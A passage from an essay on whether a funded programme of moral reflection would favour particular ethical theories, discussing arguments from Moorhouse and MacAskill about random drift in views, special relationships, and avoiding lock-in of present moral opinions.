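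People who hold the human-centred theory have several reasons to expect a chance below 75 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone choosing a birthday present for his partner. He might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection he could no longer justify giving his partner's interests special importance, and would spend the money differently. He may not regard that as an improvement. If special relationships matter in themselves, moral reflection that favours simple and impartial principles could lead people away from the truth.

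Popular values may also lose the most support through reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which views that start close together drift apart. The distance between two views grows on average with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. If most people start near the human-centred theory, random drift would move many of them away from it and bring few others towards it. The model is an illustration, not a finding about how people's views change, but it shows that a popular theory can lose support even when a programme is unbiased.

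A believer who expects good arguments to confirm her theory assumes that the theory is true, that reflection tends to lead to the truth, and that people then act on what they find. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the last two assumptions. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them alien and ignore them, or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions and trust different kinds of argument have little reason to end up in the same place. Even two committed utilitarians would do so only if they agreed on which experiences are best. These are philosophical arguments about what to expect. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect, but only suspect, that most people today would reject open-ended reflection as senseless, assume that it wouldn't change their minds, or see their wiser selves as undesirably alien.

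Suffering-focused theorists worry that reflection could persuade people to create enormous populations in which some individuals suffer terribly. Someone who is sure that causing suffering is wrong won't change her mind just because an ideal process of reflection would recommend creating such populations.

*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people might be more willing to commit to a widely endorsed process of reflection now, while nobody knows where it would lead them, than after they have seen its results. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* makes a related argument to developers of powerful AI, that if a small group has to act on humanity's behalf, it should aim for a future that is great on its own terms and avoid locking in present moral opinions. A person who is certain of her theory has less reason to agree, because she sees nothing to gain by leaving the question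 open.

The design of the programme also affects its score. Foundational Research Institute's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* includes education in the humanities and social sciences among the kinds of learning that could benefit people with many different values, because those subjects contain insights into what humans value and how they cooperate. A broad education like this is harder to mistake for recruitment than a course taught by supporters of one theory. Before paying for a large programme, the foundation could invite people who hold each theory to help choose the readings and teachers, and ask whether they would still support the programme knowing that students might reject their views.

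A pilot would provide some evidence, but it would be hard to interpret. If most participants moved towards the total-welfare theory, its supporters would conclude that the arguments were good, while human-centred critics would suspect that the foundation had paid for a total-welfare campaign. The foundation would have to estimate *h* without knowing which side was right.
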